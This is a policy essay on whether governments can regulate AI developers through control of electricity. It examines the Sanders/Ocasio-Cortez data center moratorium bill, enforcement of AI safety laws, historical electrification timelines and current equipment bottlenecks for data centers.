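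Chip controls, cloud contracts and direct regulation are more precise than control of electricity, but they also have problems. Some of the chip-based controls that Sastry and colleagues discuss still need fundamental research, and close monitoring of cloud customers could threaten their privacy. Export licenses don't cover chips that stay in the country. Control of electricity is more useful as a last resort, when a developer has ignored a lawful order to shut something down. To have that option, a government would need legal authority over the site's own generators as well as its grid connection.

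### A bill to stop construction until Congress regulates AI

The clearest attempt to make data center construction conditional on AI rules is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, 2026, with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

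The bill counts a site as an AI data center if its owner or tenants use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts a site that has more than 20 megawatts of capacity and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet of computers) or cool individual components with liquid. An ordinary rack often draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling.

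Unlike a utility meter, the rack test can identify most sites built for AI without anyone monitoring what they run. It would also flag some non-AI sites, such as a 25 MW Bitcoin mine that cools its machines in tanks of liquid. It would miss an air-cooled AI site wired for only one H100 server per rack, since such a server draws about 10 kilowatts. The "at scale" test should cover that site, but only if officials can find out what it is running.

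Construction could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws to:

- require federal approval of AI products before their release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth it creates;
- keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, let affected communities reject them, deny them subsidies, and require union jobs.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

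An individual developer could not earn permission to build by testing its models well. It could only lobby for the laws, and lobbying against the moratorium might be easier. Congress could repeal the moratorium at any time without meeting its conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

The ban on upgrades may matter more than the ban on new sites. The bill does not define an upgrade, but replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count. If so, developers could not add computing capacity by installing faster chips in their existing buildings, and their capacity would slowly shrink as chips failed. But they could still train and release models at those sites without federal approval while Congress debated the new laws.

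Under the Sanders bill, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy and water use, finances, emissions and jobs. The reports would not have to name the developers using a site or describe their training runs. The department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine and does not require utilities to withhold power. Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold the companies accountable. The bill leaves most of that work to a later law.

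The bill would also make it harder for developers to move abroad. The Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws covering everything on the list, so the ban would probably apply at first to nearly all of them, including close allies. It has no end date, so it would continue after construction resumed in the United States. The ban would do far more than any rule about electricity to keep developers from moving abroad. But Nvidia would lose a great deal of business, and foreign governments would have a strong reason to buy from Huawei.

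### The bill's prospects after the midterms

Few members of Congress supported a data center moratorium in the summer, as Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*. The midterms improved its chances. On November 17, a group of House Democrats and newly elected members urged Congress to pass the moratorium bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for most major House bills.

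Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also supported a moratorium, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). If McGovern and Pallone become chairmen in January, the bill will have a much better chance of reaching a vote. Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also called for a moratorium after the election, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

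Passing the bill would be much harder. Supporters would normally need 218 votes in the House, 60 in the Senate, and the president's signature. Data Center Watch counted only 61 newly elected members of Congress who supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government. *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* (Symons, 2026) quotes Trump promising on November 20 to "fight very hard for the data centers". Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so the bill is unlikely to become law before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

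Congress is more likely to pass narrower bills about electricity costs. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 MW pay the grid costs they cause, much as BAAJA now does for large sites. Hawley's GRID Act would bar new data centers of 20 MW or more from connecting to the grid. That would push developers to generate their own power, and the government would lose whatever leverage grid connections gave it.

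### How AI safety rules are enforced

The main AI safety measures in the United States rely on promises and fines. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

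A company that broke its promises under the accord would not automatically lose its power supply or pay a fine, but it might worry about its relations with an administration that grants export licenses and leases federal land. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law lets officials refuse or interrupt electricity. Illinois has passed a similar law, so that law probably doesn't either. The Illinois law's main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, according to the law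 firm Morrison Foerster.

These fines are small for companies of this size. The chips in a 1 GW campus lose $1 million of value in about 75 minutes. Cutting off the power, however, is such a large penalty that a regulator would hesitate to use it over a late incident report. Closing that campus for a week would waste about $134 million of chip time and disrupt every customer using it.

A fine based on revenue can fall between those extremes. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue on developers of general-purpose models, or up to $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. A regulator can match the fine to the seriousness of the violation, and the developer pays it instead of its landlord.

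The prediction that rules about models will come from other laws would be wrong if a government, without passing an AI law or using chip controls, used its control of electricity to make a large developer change how it tests its models or lets people use them. Making the developer move the work to another data center would not be enough.

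## How long electrification took and what now delays compute

Control of electricity matters most when a data center has to wait longer for power than for buildings and chips. In the past, a typical power plant took about four years to finish, a large network about seven, and a national program about twelve. Governments can now speed up the permits and grid studies a data center needs, but they have much less control over the supply of turbines and large transformers.

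### Planned and actual dates

A dash means there is no reliable planned date.

| Scale | Project | Start | Planned finish | Actual finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Volkhov dam, Soviet Union | 1921 | 1923 | 1926 | 5 |
| Plant | Shannon scheme, Ireland | August 1925 | Early 1929 | October 1929 | 4 |
| Plant | Norris Dam, Tennessee | October 1933 | – | July 1936 | Under 3 |
| Plant | Ohio Valley coal plants | October 1952 | June 1956 | 1956 | Under 4 |
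| Plant | Akosombo dam, Ghana | 1961 | – | 1965 | 4 |
| Network | Britain's first grid | December 1926 | – | September 1933 | 7 |
| Network | Pacific Intertie, western United States | 1964 | – | 1970 | 6 |
| Network | Lines to Texas wind farms | 2005 | 2012–13 | January 2014 | 8 |
| Program | Soviet regional stations | December 1920 | About 1930 | 1932 | 12 |
| Program | American farms, 90 percent connected | 1935 | 1946 | 1950 | 15 |
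| Program | French nuclear power | March 1974 | 1985, for about 80 reactors | 1990, with about 55 | 16 |
| Program | South Africa, 2.5 million connections | 1994 | 2000 | 1999 | Under 6 |
| Program | Chinese wind and solar, 1,200 GW | December 2020 | 2030 | July 2024 | Under 4 |

For American farms, the planned date is the end of the ten-year lending program that Congress approved in 1936.

The medians are four, seven and twelve years, but they depend heavily on the choice of cases. The table includes only completed projects. If it included Washington State's five nuclear plants, of which only one opened, after 12 years, the median for a plant would be more than eight years. Ireland took about three decades to connect its farms, and adding it would raise the median for programs to between 13 and 14 years. The network median is based on only three cases.

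The start dates also make the projects look faster than they were. Each date marks a law, a contract, a public commitment or the first work on site, and engineers had often spent years on surveys before then. For example, the Army had already studied the site of Norris Dam when Congress created the TVA.

### Ireland, France and China

The Irish Free State was less than three years old when it hired the German company Siemens to dam the River Shannon. The contract cost about £5.2 million, roughly a fifth of the state's annual budget. Siemens built the 85 MW power station at the same time as the lines to Dublin, Cork and other towns, and finished about half a year late. Ireland, unlike Britain, was small enough for one plant and one contractor to give it a national network in four years.

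After oil prices quadrupled, French Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced in March 1974 that the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), would order 13 large reactors within two years. Early plans called for about 80 by 1985. By 1990 France had about 55, which supplied three-quarters of its electricity. EDF cut back its orders mainly because demand grew more slowly than planners had expected, and it still had surplus power to export.

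China reached its 2030 goal for wind and solar power six years early. It added another 434 GW in 2025, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, while the United States added 53 GW of large power plants and storage. If China's additions run at 16 percent of capacity, they would supply an average of about 70 GW, more than all the world's data centers drew in 2025.

### What made projects faster

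EDF ordered 34 reactors of nearly the same 900 MW design from one manufacturer, Framatome, and typically took about six years to build each one. Crews could apply what they learned at one site to the next. Framatome could also expand its factories with confidence because a single customer had committed to years of orders. Turbine makers today have no such customer. GE Vernova, one of the three largest, has about 100 buyers for its gas equipment in 25 countries, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026).

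Compulsory access to land helped networks most. In Britain, a minister could let the electricity board run a line across private land after hearing the owner's objections. Crews put up about 26,000 towers in just over five years. A 1925 Irish law gave the government similar powers for the Shannon scheme.

Emergency powers produced the fastest results. Builders started the first large reactor at Hanford, the wartime plutonium site, in October 1943 and had it running in September 1944. The government gave the project first call on labor and materials, so other projects had to wait.

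### What held projects up

The Soviet Union had to import boilers and turbines but lacked the money to pay for them. Ireland also imported its machinery, but it had less trouble because it could borrow and because the company making the turbines was also responsible for finishing the dam.

Skilled labor is hard to replace once an industry stops building. In 2007, after about 16 years without starting a reactor in France, EDF started one at Flamanville and planned to finish it in 2012. The project had many problems, including faulty welds, and the reactor did not supply the grid until December 2024. EDF had built its earlier French reactors almost three times as fast.

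American utilities may have a similar problem. The consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune (2026) that they "got out of practice" during 25 years of nearly flat demand. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a forecast that electricity use will grow by about 5.7 percent a year over the next five years, well below the growth of the 1950s. An industry with enough trained workers and factories can therefore manage this growth, but the United States is starting with too few of both.

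Land disputes mostly delay long power lines. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008 and got final approval in 2023. They expected construction to take less than three years.

### How long the parts of a data center take now

Current figures measure different things and are only roughly comparable. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to work out when each stage of construction happened at the largest American data centers, and GlobeSt (2026) reports the range it found. National figures on how long data centers wait to join the grid are scarce, so this section uses the wait for power plants, from Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie provides estimates for transformers, reported in Power Magazine, and for turbines,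 reported in EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*. Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026) adds a manufacturer's figure for turbines. The transmission figure is from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

| Item | Current time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt-scale data center | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years, from construction to operation | GlobeSt |
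| Grid connection for a power plant | 4.6 years, the median in 2023 | Works in Progress |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 6 years | Penrod; EconoTimes |
| Large power transformer | 2.5 years on average in 2025 | Power Magazine |
| New transmission line | 10 years on average | Institute for Progress |
| Nuclear reactor | About 10 years from first concrete | The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle, Georgia |

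A data center can sometimes connect to the grid faster than a power plant, but in 2024 the utility Dominion warned that large data centers in Northern Virginia might wait up to seven years.

The waits for gas turbines are long because manufacturers have years of orders to fill. GE Vernova had 122 GW of gas equipment under contract in October, as Ehsan reports, and shipped 5 GW in the third quarter. At that rate, it would need about six years to deliver it all. It had already sold delivery slots for 2032, and its prices per kilowatt for 2026 orders were about 50 percent higher than for 2025 orders. Siemens Energy had close to 70 GW on order in August, which would take a little over three years to fill if it makes about 22 GW a year as planned.

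Both companies are adding capacity, but neither wants idle factories if AI demand falls. Siemens Energy expects turbine demand to stay high, perhaps until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, may become a tighter limit. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported in November that orders for large ones can take more than three years. Trapnell's *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect the supply of transformers and other grid equipment to fall well behind American demand as early as 2027. According to Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026), data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, and a trade disruption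 could raise the transformer shortfall to 25 percent. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by half, but only by 2030.

### One gigawatt starting in January 2027

Suppose a developer owns a suitable site in January 2027 and wants to run a full gigawatt there as soon as possible. It can wait for firm grid service or power the site itself with small gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) puts small turbines at 18 to 24 months from order to operation, and the table uses the longer time. The table also allows 24 months for buildings, the top of Goldman Sachs's range for a typical data center once it has permits. The times for permits, nearby lines and the gas pipeline are rough assumptions.

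| Step | Time allowed | Finish with grid supply | Finish with on-site supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building permits and design | 6 months | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| Buildings and chips, after permits | 24 months | June 2029 | June 2029 |
| Grid study and agreement | 12 months | December 2027 | – |
| Substation and nearby lines, after the agreement | 30 months | June 2030 | – |
| Large transformers, ordered after the agreement | 36 months | December 2030 | – |
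| Air permit for the power plant | 12 months | – | December 2027 |
| Gas pipeline | 24 months | – | December 2028 |
| Small turbines | 24 months | – | December 2028 |
| Full gigawatt running | | December 2030 | June 2029 |

With grid supply, the buildings stand idle for 18 months until the transformers are ready. On-site supply avoids this delay because the power is ready before the buildings and chips.

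The developer could shorten the grid route by ordering transformers in January 2027, before it has an agreement. They would arrive by the end of 2029, and the last step would be the nearby lines, finished in June 2030. But the developer would risk being stuck with expensive equipment if the utility turned down the site or required a different voltage. FERC's reforms could also shorten the study. If it took three months instead of twelve and everything after it moved up, the original grid schedule would end in March 2030.

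Some sites would take much longer. If the agreement depended on a new long-distance line that took the average ten years, firm service would begin in late 2037, and almost any developer would choose another site or accept non-firm service. On-site power can also be late. A large, efficient turbine with a six-year wait would not arrive until 2033. If a rush of buyers pushed the wait for small turbines from two years to three, the power plant would be finished six months after the buildings.

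### The dispute over whether power is the main limit

Many of the people who buy and sell AI chips say a shortage of power is holding them back. Works in Progress quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman to this effect. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company was short of power rather than chips, according to the newsletter ruima. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and said slow permitting was one reason this would be hard to supply.

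Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity but is bad at connecting customers and power plants to it. In 2024, 42 percent of the Texas grid's capacity went unused half the time. Grid operators usually take applications in order of arrival, so developers apply early and submit many requests, and applicants have withdrawn 72 percent of requests since 2000. The magazine suggests auctioning places in a faster queue, which would favor projects likely to get built. AI developers would presumably win many of those auctions because a year's delay costs them so much.

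Epoch AI's essay argues that power will probably add months, not years, to construction times. Chips in a frontier data center cost roughly ten times as much as the power, so a company willing to buy the chips would still buy the electricity if its price tripled. The essay estimates that American AI data centers will need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, or about 100 GW if growth is aggressive. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone plan to make more than 200 GW of gas turbines by then, and solar could add around 40 GW of usable power. By one estimate, the existing grid could take on about 76 GW of data centers if they cut their use by 0.25 percent over the year, mostly at peak hours.

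Those figures need to be adjusted down because the turbine makers sell worldwide. American customers recently provided 20 to 40 percent of their revenue, and the same share of 200 GW would be 40 to 80 GW. Planners might count on 32 to 64 GW of that at peak, and factories, households and the replacement of retiring coal plants would also draw on it. Gas alone therefore could not supply 100 GW of new data centers, though gas and flexible grid service together might. PJM has had trouble getting flexible service approved, as FERC's rejection in October showed.

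The two sides are partly talking about different things. A rich developer can buy its way past a queue, and the growth of on-site power in 2026 suggests that Epoch AI is right about companies like xAI and Meta. But developers cannot all do this at once, because factory output limits the industry as a whole, and money can raise that limit only slowly. When a developer outbids a utility for a transformer, the utility waits longer or pays more. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Newsweek that households will face higher bills and less reliable service as a result.

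### Whether chips, memory or finance run out first

Data center projects are running late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to half of the world's data center projects due that year might face delays, according to the research firm Sightline Climate. Builders had not visibly started on as much as 11 GW of that capacity. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that up to half of the year's capacity was still at risk. The year before had gone better, with 26 percent of 110 projects late, according to Latitude Media.

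These numbers are weaker evidence about power than they seem. Some lateness is normal, since Goldman Sachs finds that only about 72 percent of data centers due within a year have historically opened on time. It forecasts about 60 percent for the coming year. Developers also announce the same project in several regions and build only the best one. Goldman Sachs lists supply chain and labor shortages as the most common causes of delay. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* instead names access to electricity as the biggest obstacle, with about 600 GW of proposed American projects still lacking a power supply and only 183 GW covered by agreements with utilities. Most of the 600 GW is probably speculative, since it is six times Epoch AI's aggressive forecast for 2030.

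Memory could become a limit before power does. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and a new memory factory takes years to build. AI companies can outbid phone makers when memory is scarce, so a shortage would probably raise their costs before it delayed them. They could obtain less extra memory this way as their share of the supply grew.

A memory shortage would weaken the bargaining power of governments that control electricity. If a developer cannot get the chips for a site until 2030, it loses little when a state delays the grid connection from 2029 to 2030, so it would have no reason to accept conditions for an earlier connection.

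Finance was probably not the immediate limit on compute in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans for data centers and chips that Anthropic would use. Lenders arranged much of this debt when the company's annualized revenue was far smaller than the sum it needed. But they wanted help with the risk, and Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 8.5 percent interest on a junior portion without that promise and 5.75 percent on most of the rest.

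The financing strain since November could change this, especially for companies without a supplier willing to share the risk. Lenders would then fund fewer data centers, and the turbine queue would shorten as buyers gave up their places.

China has ample power but is short of the best chips, which offers some support for the view that chips can matter more than power. A comparable test isn't possible in America, because companies there face several shortages at once and fix whichever is delaying them most.

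### What governments can speed up

In early 2025, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed that the federal government set up "Special Compute Zones" for campuses of at least 5 GW. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. The institute considers faster access to energy the most valuable benefit the government can offer AI companies. It wants officials to use the Defense Production Act to speed up permits and ease supply shortages.

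History suggests that a determined government could deliver the first such campus within a few years. The project would resemble Norris Dam or Hanford more than a national program, because officials could give one site their full attention. A second and third campus would be harder because they would need equipment from the same factories and, eventually, new transmission lines. Emergency powers have rarely produced such lines in under five years.

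Permits and studies are the easiest steps to shorten, since they depend mainly on officials' time. On the 2027 schedule, however, cutting the building permit from six months to one would not open a grid-supplied site any sooner, because the transformers would still arrive in December 2030. The same change could open an on-site campus five months sooner, because its buildings finish last.

Priority orders under the Defense Production Act can move one customer's transformer ahead of another's, but they don't increase the number the factory makes that year. The act also lets the government lend money for new factories or promise to buy their output, which would increase supply in perhaps three or four years. France got its reactors quickly because EDF had made similar commitments at the start. A government that wants more bargaining power over compute in 2030 would therefore have to order equipment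 in 2027, probably before it knows which developers will need it. It could then offer a connection years earlier than its rivals could, which is worth far more to a developer than a fast permit.

Governments could also order far too much equipment. Demand fell short of forecasts in both France and Washington State, and someone had to pay for the surplus. Spare transformers would at least be useful as replacements, because many of those in service are decades old.

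### Forecasts to check in 2028 and 2030

Several public forecasts are specific enough to test. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports the electricity estimate for 2028, which comes from a study backed by the Energy Department.

| Date | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Microsoft's Fairwater data center is fully running | Epoch AI |
| January 2028 | The first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus opens | Epoch AI |
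| Summer 2028 | Texas does not have enough power to meet demand | Works in Progress, citing the grid operator |
| End of 2028 | American data centers use 325 to 580 TWh a year | eWeek |
| End of 2028 | American AI needs at least 50 GW | Anthropic |
| End of 2028 | Siemens Energy can make over 30 GW of gas turbines a year | Epoch AI |
| 2030 | The United States has acute shortages of grid equipment | Trapnell |
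| 2030 | Power has added months, not years, to construction times | Epoch AI |

The Texas forecast is the most likely to fail, because it includes many projects that will never open, and the governor's pause will remove some of the others. The electricity range, equivalent to an average draw of 37 to 66 GW, is so wide that only an extreme result would fall outside it.

Epoch AI's forecast matters most for governments' bargaining power. A fair test of it would measure how long finished gigawatt sites waited for power in 2029 and 2030. If most sites, including those of smaller companies, waited less than a year, refusing a grid connection would be a weak threat. If many waited two years or more while chips were easy to buy, power would be the main limit after all.

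The record suggests that government haste does little to speed up the supply of scarce equipment. Governments would have proved more effective than that if federal orders or loans cut the usual wait for large transformers to less than 18 months by 2030, without a slump in demand.
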